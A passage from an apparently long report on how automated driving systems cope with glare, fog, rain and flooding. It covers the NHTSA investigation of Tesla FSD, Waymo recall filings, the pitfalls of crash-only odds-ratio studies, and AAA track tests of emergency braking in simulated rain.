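When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed photon counting or in which cars. It has since asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the hardware that can run it. For each crash, Tesla must say whether the car had the feature and whether it would have improved detection. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its degradation detection because of photon counting. Such a change could be reasonable, since a camera that works better in sun glare needs fewer warnings, but if Tesla overestimated the improvement, drivers would get fewer warnings even though the cameras had barely improved.

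Tesla's notes for FSD version 13.2.1, released in December 2024, also mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked views. According to TTNews, executives said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the issues NHTSA had raised. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, published by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), reports that version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts how FSD controls its speed in bad weather. An AI system wrote that article from public information, so the point needs confirmation. Slowing down in poor visibility would be sensible whichever sensors a car has, provided the software detects when to do so.

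### The driver's duty to supervise

Tesla's other main defence is that FSD does not drive the car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. This argument has some force in glare and fog, because the driver can see the glare too, and thick fog, unlike a hidden software fault, is obvious to anyone watching the road. On this view, a driver should not need an on-screen warning to know when to take over.

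Drivers cannot reliably judge what the cameras can detect from what they see themselves. A sun visor or a turn of the head may help a person but not a fixed camera, and the car may keep steering smoothly after its detection range has shrunk. A driver who has watched FSD handle bad weather before might trust it more than their own eyes. In the nine crashes, NHTSA suspects that drivers may not have known that the conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its first letter, NHTSA also said that drivers may not realise they are responsible for choosing the conditions in which the system operates.

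Despite the weather warnings in its owner's manual, Tesla has said on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 such examples from Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Other examples concern driver attention more than weather, including videos of drivers dancing and making espresso. NHTSA had already emailed Tesla in May 2024 about its messages on driver engagement, five months before opening the investigation.

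These statements make it harder for Tesla to rely on the manual alone, but they do not prove that any of the nine drivers misunderstood the system, because nobody has shown that the drivers read them. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any research it has done into whether customers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility.

The investigation focuses on what the car can detect, whereas NHTSA's earlier work on Tesla's Autopilot concentrated on keeping drivers attentive. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that the Autopilot investigation had put the responsibility on the driver and had not examined why the cars failed to stop for emergency vehicles. NHTSA is still considering driver attention, and has asked Tesla where drivers may put their hands, which activities are acceptable while FSD is on, and how those affect the time drivers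 need to take over.

### What nine crashes can establish

The nine crashes show that the failure happens on public roads and can be fatal. They are unlikely to be unrelated accidents, because late or missing alerts recur among them. That is a good reason to investigate further, especially since NHTSA regards the conditions as common.

The nine failures, like the individual crashes described earlier, cannot be used to calculate how often the system fails, because drives on which FSD detects heavy glare and the driver takes over in time usually go unreported. They could have come from 20 dangerous encounters, which would be an appalling rate, or from several million, which might compare well with human drivers.

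To calculate FSD's failure rate in poor visibility, NHTSA would ideally divide failures by the distance driven with FSD on in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual driving, since July 2024. It could use this to calculate crashes per mile with FSD on, at least for the months covered. To calculate the risk in poor visibility, it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in poor visibility, which it did not ask for in that question. Weather records for the whole fleet would not provide that figure, because drivers may well switch FSD off when they see fog, or switch it on because they are struggling to see.

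Even if the denominator were known exactly, a crash rate based on nine crashes would be very uncertain. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 4 to 17. Under-reporting could mean the true figure is higher still. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began in 2021 with 11 reports of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and the agency eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, the Associated Press reported. An opening count can therefore be a poor predictor of the final one, although the larger figure covers a broader set of crashes and is no reason to expect the FSD count to grow in proportion.

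For the same reasons, the nine crashes cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous in glare than a human driver, or whether Teslas with radar would have crashed less often. NHTSA can find a defect without answering either question if it decides that FSD's failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver poses an unreasonable risk to safety. How the system fails may matter as much to that decision as how often it fails.

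### The position in December 2026

NHTSA originally gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer the July questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of them and that NHTSA agreed the next day, moving the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the most important questions, which cover photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, driver alerts and false alarms.

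As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of those answers, and NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor the closure of the case. Much of what Tesla has submitted may never become public. In December 2024, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The response included Tesla's internal analysis of how effective FSD is.

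*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The agency aims to finish that stage within 18 months, by September 2027. Tesla could file a recall voluntarily before then. NHTSA has asked the company whether it intends to file one for each relevant software change and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons are.

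## Recalls and incident reports from driverless taxi fleets

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras and on a human driver to correct its mistakes. Waymo's driverless taxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have still driven into floodwater, hit a utility pole and entered closed roads. Some of the best public accounts of these failures are recall filings, known as Part 573 reports, in which a company must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy.

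Waymo owns its cars and runs much the same software on all of them, so a fault in one car usually leads to a recall of the whole fleet. The vehicle counts in recall filings are therefore easy to misread, since a recall of several thousand cars can follow a single incident.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Nobody was hurt.

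Waymo said that on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Of the four kinds of failure set out earlier, this was a wrong response, because the sensors had picked up the water and the software had recognised it as a possible danger. Stopping distance was probably not the problem, since a car travelling at 40 mph can stop in about 23 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

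Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to software that had no "hard-stop condition" for water. That explanation is consistent with the defect but goes further than Waymo's account. The software may also have been less likely to stop on fast roads, where a stationary car can cause a crash. This would explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, though Waymo has not confirmed it.

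The car had only detected that the water might be impassable. Cameras and lidar cannot detect the road under muddy water, and a shallow flood can look much like a deep one. A car with a detailed map could in principle work out the depth, because still water is level. If the edge of the flood meets the road 60 centimetres above the lowest point of a dip, the water is 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. The calculation fails if the road has washed away, and it does not measure the current.

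When software can't reliably estimate the depth of water on the road, it needs a threshold for how much risk justifies a stop. Suppose that driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. In a storm, this rule would stop cars in front of many harmless puddles.

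Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident, and its safety board decided on 24 April to conduct a recall. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation automated driving system. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. These limits make cars less likely to encounter flooding, but the filing describes no change to how they respond to it.

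In a letter dated 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of such a report.

### A flood before the flood warning

On 20 May, a month after the interim limits took effect, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the city's main newspaper, AJC (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo, which uses National Weather Service alerts as one input to its weather monitoring, said the flooding began before the service had issued any. Waymo did not answer when AJC (2026) asked how its cars would respond to a burst water main, which would trigger no weather alert.

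One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a different Waymo that afternoon, and her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to back it out. A quarter of an hour later, it entered a flooded street at its usual speed, stood there for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge, and an agent had to back it out again.

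The second of these incidents does not match the recall, which concerns cars that detect water and slow down. If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, the car either failed to detect the water or badly underestimated it. At the bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through with less trouble, but the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water. A human driver might have judged the depth by watching the other cars. This is one passenger's account, without the car's logs, but it suggests that the flood problem involved how the cars perceived water as well as how they responded to it, which was the problem Waymo named.

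The Next Web concluded that Waymo's "software patch" had not worked, but Waymo was still developing the change to its driving software. The interim remedy was to limit where and when cars could drive. Those limits depended on Waymo knowing about a flood before its cars reached it, and in Atlanta it did not. There had also been earlier warnings besides the one in San Antonio. SFist (2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stalling on flooded streets in Austin, and similar incidents in other cities.

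### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

Waymo's other recalls also concern scenes its software handled badly. The table lists them by filing date, though Waymo had completed several of the fixes before filing.

| Filed | Vehicles | Scene | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup truck towed backwards | Software, in all cars by 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | Software and map updates, May and June 2024 |
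| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Software, released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | More than 3,000 | Stopped school buses | Software, in all cars by the filing date |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lanes | Interim limits only |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Software, in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now |
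| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Software, completed on 6 November 2026 |

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, one of its cars hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle and partly across the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

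The cars detected the pickup, but their software predicted its motion wrongly because it was not moving in the direction it pointed. Vehicles normally travel roughly where they point, so prediction software can usefully assume that they will. But if a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second points 20 degrees away from its true path, this assumption puts it 3.4 metres too far to one side after one second, which is about the width of a lane. The second collision also shows a weakness of fleets, since two cars with the same software made the same mistake within minutes, where two human drivers might have read the scene differently.

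On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The alley had poles on both sides, level with the road instead of behind a kerb, according to The Robot Report. The pole was stationary, so the car had no movement to predict. Its software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do. That was badly wrong for a pole, though a low score is useful for objects such as plastic bags, which a car should not brake hard to avoid.

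The map should have served as a backup, but it did not show a hard edge between the poles and the drivable part of the alley. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The recall, set out in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covers software from before 29 May and maps from before 4 June. WTOP (2024) reports that the new software responds better to poles and similar permanent objects in general.

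In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), the safety researcher Philip Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, the crash happened only because the car was pulling over, the pole's score was wrongly low and the map had a gap, all at the same time. He also asks how the low score got through code reviews, simulation and road tests, which Waymo had not explained. Testers may have driven past thousands of poles without the score making a difference, because a car would not try to drive behind a kerb, where those poles stood.

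The third recall followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo's cars in May 2024, a year before the recall filing. According to Fortune (2024), the agency's investigations of automated vehicles then relied heavily on crashes companies had reported under its Standing General Order.

A chain across a driveway is difficult for both lidar and cameras. If a lidar's rows of laser pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, and a thin chain can hang between two rows. Even if a few pulses hit the chain, the software still has to classify a handful of points in mid-air as an obstacle or noise. The public descriptions of the recall do not make clear whether Waymo's cars missed the barriers or detected and then dismissed them.

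### Closed roads and hidden police officers

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

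Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second is an error of response rather than perception, since a car that swerves through a gap in the cones to avoid a slow truck may have classified every cone correctly. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

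Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, and it is still working on a remedy. The June update may have reduced the number of such incidents per mile, but it did not eliminate them.

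The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Unlike a human driver, the car apparently stopped following the instruction once the officer was hidden. Uber's software in Tempe similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

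### When stopping causes the trouble

Stopping or pulling over is a sensible fallback when a single car has a problem, but it works less well when many cars stop at once or when cars stop in the wrong place.

The San Francisco Chronicle reported that five Waymo cars stopped in thick fog on a residential street in San Francisco in April 2023 and blocked traffic. The cars recognised that visibility was too poor, which NHTSA alleges Tesla's software failed to do, but they did not manage the simpler task of getting out of the way. Waymo said that it planned software updates to improve how its cars handled both fog and parking.

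In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions across the city. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late, and this delay, rather than perception, was the main problem.

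Remote support for driverless taxis can quickly fall behind. In a hypothetical fleet, 40 remote workers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can handle 80 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 arrive every minute and the queue grows by 120 a minute. A check that normally adds a few seconds can then hold a car at a junction for many minutes, and the stationary cars create more traffic for the others.

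Flooding caused problems again on 18 November 2026, when a storm hit San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of water coming out of manholes on Oak Street. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach the company's support line.

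On Oak Street the car stopped beside water that other traffic could cross, the opposite of the error in San Antonio, where the car failed to stop when it should have. Stopping unnecessarily is a much better mistake than failing to stop, although a stopped taxi may block a lane that a fire engine needs. Human drivers did worse that morning in at least one place, where firefighters had to rescue two people from cars stranded in the water.

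Many vehicles in a fleet can also stop for reasons unrelated to the road. In April 2026, a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu standing in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

### Weather limits and suspensions

Regulators set some of the weather limits on driverless taxis. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles first allowed Waymo to charge for rides in 2022, the permit covered rain and light fog. The department approved a wider operational design domain on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. About a year later, the department closed the freeways to the company.

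Within the permitted domain, Waymo decides from day to day where its cars can go. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reports that after the incident, the company limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur and changed its procedures for intense rain. The recall filing gives no figure for rainfall or water depth, so outsiders cannot check whether Waymo kept to its limits on a particular day.

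The most drastic limit is to suspend service. Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio in late April and in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston during the May storms. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. In November, the company reduced its Bay Area fleet as the storm approached but did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Cars had already stalled in the water by then.

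A suspension protects passengers only if it begins before the cars get into trouble, and it leaves people without transport in bad weather, when they may need it most. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews that the pause in May was responsible in the short term, but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everything else does. He expects Waymo to need much more data from flooded roads, probably including some from cars with human drivers.

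### Faults with a name

In most of the recalls where filings or news reports identify a fault, the car detected the important object but then mispredicted its movement, underestimated the danger or chose the wrong response. This supports the argument that more sensors do not solve every problem. It is weaker evidence that Waymo's sensors rarely miss anything, because engineers can trace a mistake more easily when the object appears in the car's data. If no sensor detected the object, engineers have much less evidence to examine unless the car hits it.

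A company also has to describe a defect before it can issue a recall, and some failures are hard to describe precisely. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which operates robotaxis with Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. The agency cited "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". That may be a fair judgement of how the cars drive, but an engineer could not tell from it what to change. Waymo's recalls do not cover the San Francisco fog stops or the power-cut delays, although both disrupted traffic more than the pole collision did.

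A recall may not fix the fault it identifies. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Every affected car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

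## What crash statistics show about weather and light

No public data show whether automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers in glare, fog or rain. To calculate a crash rate for fog, researchers need both the number of crashes and the miles driven in fog, but US rules require companies to report only the crashes. Some researchers have therefore studied the crashes alone.

### Dawn, dusk and rain

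*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) draws on 2,100 crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, and about 35,000 involving ordinary cars. Its main analysis uses 548 California crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each one with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at the same place or, for some junctions and city streets, within five miles. They also controlled for day of the week and time of day, so that rush hours and busy junctions would not distort the comparison.

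A statistical model then estimated which features were more common in the automated crashes, with the results given as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something is the case divided by the chance that it is not. For example, if 18 of 100 automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, the odds are 18 to 82, or 0.22. If 4 of 100 crashes of human-driven vehicles did, the odds are 4 to 96, or 0.042. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 5.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that crashes at dawn or dusk were equally common in both groups.

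| Condition | Odds ratio, automated against human crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Fog | Not reported | – |

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows and changing light confuse the sensors at dawn and dusk, and that radar and lidar help in rain. Both ideas are plausible, but the study did not examine what any car's sensors detected. Abdel-Aty and Ding also write that radar can detect objects more than 150 metres away in fog or rain, where a person may see only about 10 metres. Only extraordinarily dense fog would reduce visibility that much. The study gives no odds ratio for fog, so it provides no evidence that automated vehicles cope better in it.

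### Why 5.25 is not a crash rate

In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, and the odds ratio can approximate how much something raises the risk of the disease. In this study, every vehicle in both groups had crashed. The odds ratio therefore compares the circumstances of automated crashes with those of human crashes. Leaving the matching aside, it breaks down like this:

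odds ratio = [(a₁/a₀) ÷ (h₁/h₀)] × [(m₁/m₀) ÷ (n₁/n₀)]

Automated vehicles' crash rate per mile is a₁ at dawn and dusk and a₀ at other times. The corresponding rates for human drivers are h₁ and h₀. Automated vehicles drive m₁ miles at dawn and dusk and m₀ miles at other times, and people drive n₁ and n₀.

The result could be 5.25 because automated vehicles get much worse at dusk, or because they do an unusually large share of their driving then. Even a fleet that is safer than people at dusk could produce this ratio. If both groups drove at the same times, it would result from a fleet having half the human crash rate at dusk and about a tenth of the human rate during the rest of the day.

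The abstract nevertheless states that automated vehicles' crashes "occur more frequently" than human drivers' crashes at dawn and dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their methods section that direct comparisons are "still not viable" because the two groups' exposure is so unequal, and their supplement describes the number of crashes per distance travelled as crucial.

### Problems with the sample

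The confidence interval for dawn and dusk is wide because few crashes happen then. Those crashes made up 3.5 percent of the 2,100 automated and driver assistance crashes, and the same share of 548 crashes would be only 19.

Both patterns are reversed in the raw data. Of the automated and driver assistance crashes, 3.5 percent happened at dawn or dusk and 11 percent in rain, compared with 4.9 percent and 5 percent of the human crashes. Much of the reversal for rain comes from combining two types of system. The share of crashes in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for driver assistance than for automated driving systems, which implies shares of roughly 18 and 4.5 percent. The driver assistance crashes also came from a national database, while the human crashes were all in California, where it rains less than in much of the country.

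The reversal for dawn and dusk is harder to explain, and the matching may have contributed. When a crash at 6 p.m. is compared only with others at about 6 p.m., the recorded light differs mainly because of the season, or because a company and a police officer described similar light differently. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not specify how close in time crashes had to be to count as a match.

The two groups also come from different kinds of records. The human crashes come from police reports, while the automated ones come from company reports, which California requires even for slight damage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, later examined 736 US crashes in which automation was engaged. It concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police.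 Many of the 548 automated crashes may therefore have been scrapes too minor to appear often in the human data.

In some of the crashes, a person was driving the automated vehicle. In the full dataset, automated vehicles hit human-driven cars from behind in 67 cases, and the automated system was off in 72 percent of them. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not mention excluding crashes with the system off from the matched analysis.

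*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) also uses California crash reports, together with a questionnaire and data on emergency braking by driverless taxis in China. It lists adverse environments among the risk factors, but it covers how severe the crashes were, not how often they happened per mile.

### A fleet that parks in fog

The odds ratio for rain may be low because companies keep many of their cars off the road in bad weather. In an invented example, people and an automated fleet each drive 1 billion miles, but the fleet stays parked in nearly all fog.

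| | Clear miles (millions) | Crashes in clear weather | Fog miles (millions) | Crashes in fog | Share of crashes in fog | Crashes per million fog miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 980 | 1,960 | 20 | 80 | 3.9% | 4 |
| Fleet | 999 | 999 | 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |

In fog, the fleet crashes 2.5 times as often per mile as people do. It has only 10 crashes in fog to their 80 because it parks in fog and so drives far fewer miles in it. The odds ratio for fog, about 0.25, makes the fleet look especially safe because it is calculated from crashes alone. The low count is no reason to let the fleet drive in fog more often.

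Separate mileage figures for fog would partly correct this mistake. A fleet that drives in thin fog but parks in thick fog would still have an easier task than people who drive in both. The nine Tesla crashes described earlier also have no matching figure for miles driven in poor visibility.

### How much worse people drive

Researchers rarely know how many miles people drive in each kind of weather, but they can partly avoid the problem by comparing conditions at each crash with conditions at the same place at other times. Redelmeier and Raza (2017), in *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, studied almost 7,000 patients hospitalised after crashes. They compared the weather at the hour of each crash with that at the same hour a week earlier and a week later. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16 percent higher in bright sunlight, with a confidence interval of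 9 to 24 percent. The increase was largest in the early afternoon, when the sun is high, so glare from a low sun is unlikely to be the main cause. Redelmeier and Raza suspect that bright light makes people misjudge distances.

Rain has a larger effect. Qiu and Nixon (2008) combined earlier studies in *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes* and found that rain raised the crash rate by 71 percent and the injury rate by 49 percent. Estimates for fog are much less certain, because fog is patchy, the nearest weather station may miss it, and some people postpone trips.

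A fair test of automated vehicles has to account for how much more often human drivers crash in rain. Their crash rate rises by more than 50 percent, so an automated vehicle that is safer than human drivers in dry weather could crash 50 percent more often in rain and still have a larger advantage over them there.

### What the federal crash reports record

The only national data on these crashes come from NHTSA's Standing General Order. Until June 2025, its form had lighting options for daylight, dawn or dusk, and darkness with or without street lights (NHTSA, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, 2025). For weather, a company could choose clear, cloudy, rain, snow, severe wind, or a single category for fog and smoke. The form had no specific option for sun glare or dust, only a box for "other" weather. A company could therefore record a crash like the one near Rimrock as happening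 in clear weather and mention the glare only in the written narrative.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report's narrative confidential. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows such requests for only two other items, the system's version and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. Researchers studying weather may therefore be unable to see the description of the glare or whether the company considered the conditions suitable.

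The public entries can also be incomplete. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a car may transmit within minutes that an airbag has deployed, while the company knows nothing about the road surface. Companies do not have to investigate further. They must update certain fields if they learn more, but the weather field is not among them.

The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, changed which crashes companies must report. Previously, they had to report every crash of a vehicle using an automated driving system. If nobody is hurt, no airbag deploys and no vehicle is towed, they now report the crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or it struck something. Minor crashes in which another car bumps a robotaxi from behind no longer appear in the data, so a fall in crash numbers after that date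 may not mean safer driving. For vehicles using driver assistance, companies do not have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. They now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on the reports that were most useful in safety reviews. The changes are reasonable for a database designed to find defects, but they make long-term comparisons harder. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new order dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting.

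NHTSA also cut the number of fields. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which appears to follow the new federal form, adds dust storms but has no column for lighting. If the federal form has dropped lighting too, researchers will have to infer it from the time of the crash. That will be imprecise around sunset, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year of the crash date, and sunset in San Francisco shifts by about 45 minutes during September.

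Companies still do not have to report mileage. NHTSA has planned a rule that might require it, along with fleet sizes, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. With total mileage, researchers could calculate each company's overall crash rate, but not its crash rate in fog.

### Waymo's record in all conditions

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95 percent less common. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

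Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar result. It found that, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

Waymo divides its results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by weather or light. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis, also sorts crashes by type, into 11 categories. Waymo says it lacks the data on human driving needed to compare crash rates by weather or light. Its mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for time of day either, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.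 Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same cities accounts for the local climate, but not for storms in which people kept driving and Waymo suspended its service.

A low overall crash rate can hide a high rate in rare conditions. Suppose that 1 percent of Waymo's miles were in fog and that its injury crash rate in fog was three times the human average, or 11.3 per million miles. Those crashes would contribute only 0.11 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. Without them, its overall rate would be 85 percent below the human average instead of 82 percent.

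The overall rate is better evidence about dawn and dusk, which are much more common than fog. If these hours made up 5 percent of Waymo's miles and its injury crash rate then was 5.25 times the human average, they would add 0.99 crashes per million miles to the overall rate, which is more than Waymo recorded in all conditions together. Its cars can therefore hardly be five times as dangerous as human drivers at that time of day, though they may still do worse at dusk than at noon. Abdel-Aty and Ding's sample included older vehicles from several companies, so this does not rule out a serious problem in those vehicles.

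Waymo could also answer part of the question about fog now by publishing its crashes and miles in fog, without waiting for better data on human drivers. Its public crash file gives the day and place of each crash, which researchers could compare with weather records, but its mileage file is divided by area and not by time, so they can't tell how many miles it drove in fog. If fog made up just 0.5 percent of its driving, Waymo would have driven about 1.4 million miles in fog. At the average human rate, it would have had about five injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo were no safer than that, it would have only about a 4 percent chance of having one or none.

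## Track tests and other controlled experiments on vehicles

On a test track, researchers stage every encounter with fog, glare or darkness, so they know how often cars got through one without crashing, which crash records don't show. They can also repeat a run and change only the light, the rain or a pedestrian's clothing, so any consistent difference in the results probably comes from that change. But track tests don't show how common these conditions are on real roads, and the results apply only to the cars and software tested.

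Most of these tests concern automatic emergency braking, in which a human drives and the system brakes only when it predicts a collision. It is not Level 2 driver assistance, but it often uses the same cameras and radar as a Level 2 system, and it may be the last safeguard when that system misses a stopped car, as in the BlueCruise crashes.

### Simulated rain

In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, simulated moderate to heavy rain on a closed course. It drove test cars towards a stopped vehicle in their lane to see whether emergency braking would prevent a crash (Michigan Business Network, *Rained Out*, 2021). AAA also tested lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. The table combines figures from Euronews (2021) and CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance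 Impeded* (2021).

| Test | Ideal conditions | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the stopped vehicle at 25 mph | 0% | 17% |
| Hit the stopped vehicle at 35 mph | 0% | 33% |
| Crossed the lane markings | 37% | 69% |

The road surface stayed dry, so loss of tyre grip did not cause the crashes. The simulated rain must have made the systems detect the vehicle too late or not at all. Late detection matters more at 35 mph because a car needs about twice the distance to brake from that speed as from 25 mph. The researchers noted that the cars would have needed even more room on a wet road.

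In rain, the lane-keeping systems crossed the markings in 69 percent of cases, a higher failure rate than for braking, but they also did so in more than a third of cases without rain. Rain was clearly responsible for the braking failures but for only about half of the lane departures. These figures are averages across several cars that are now at least five years old, so they are a poor guide to any particular car on sale today.

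### Reflective clothing at night

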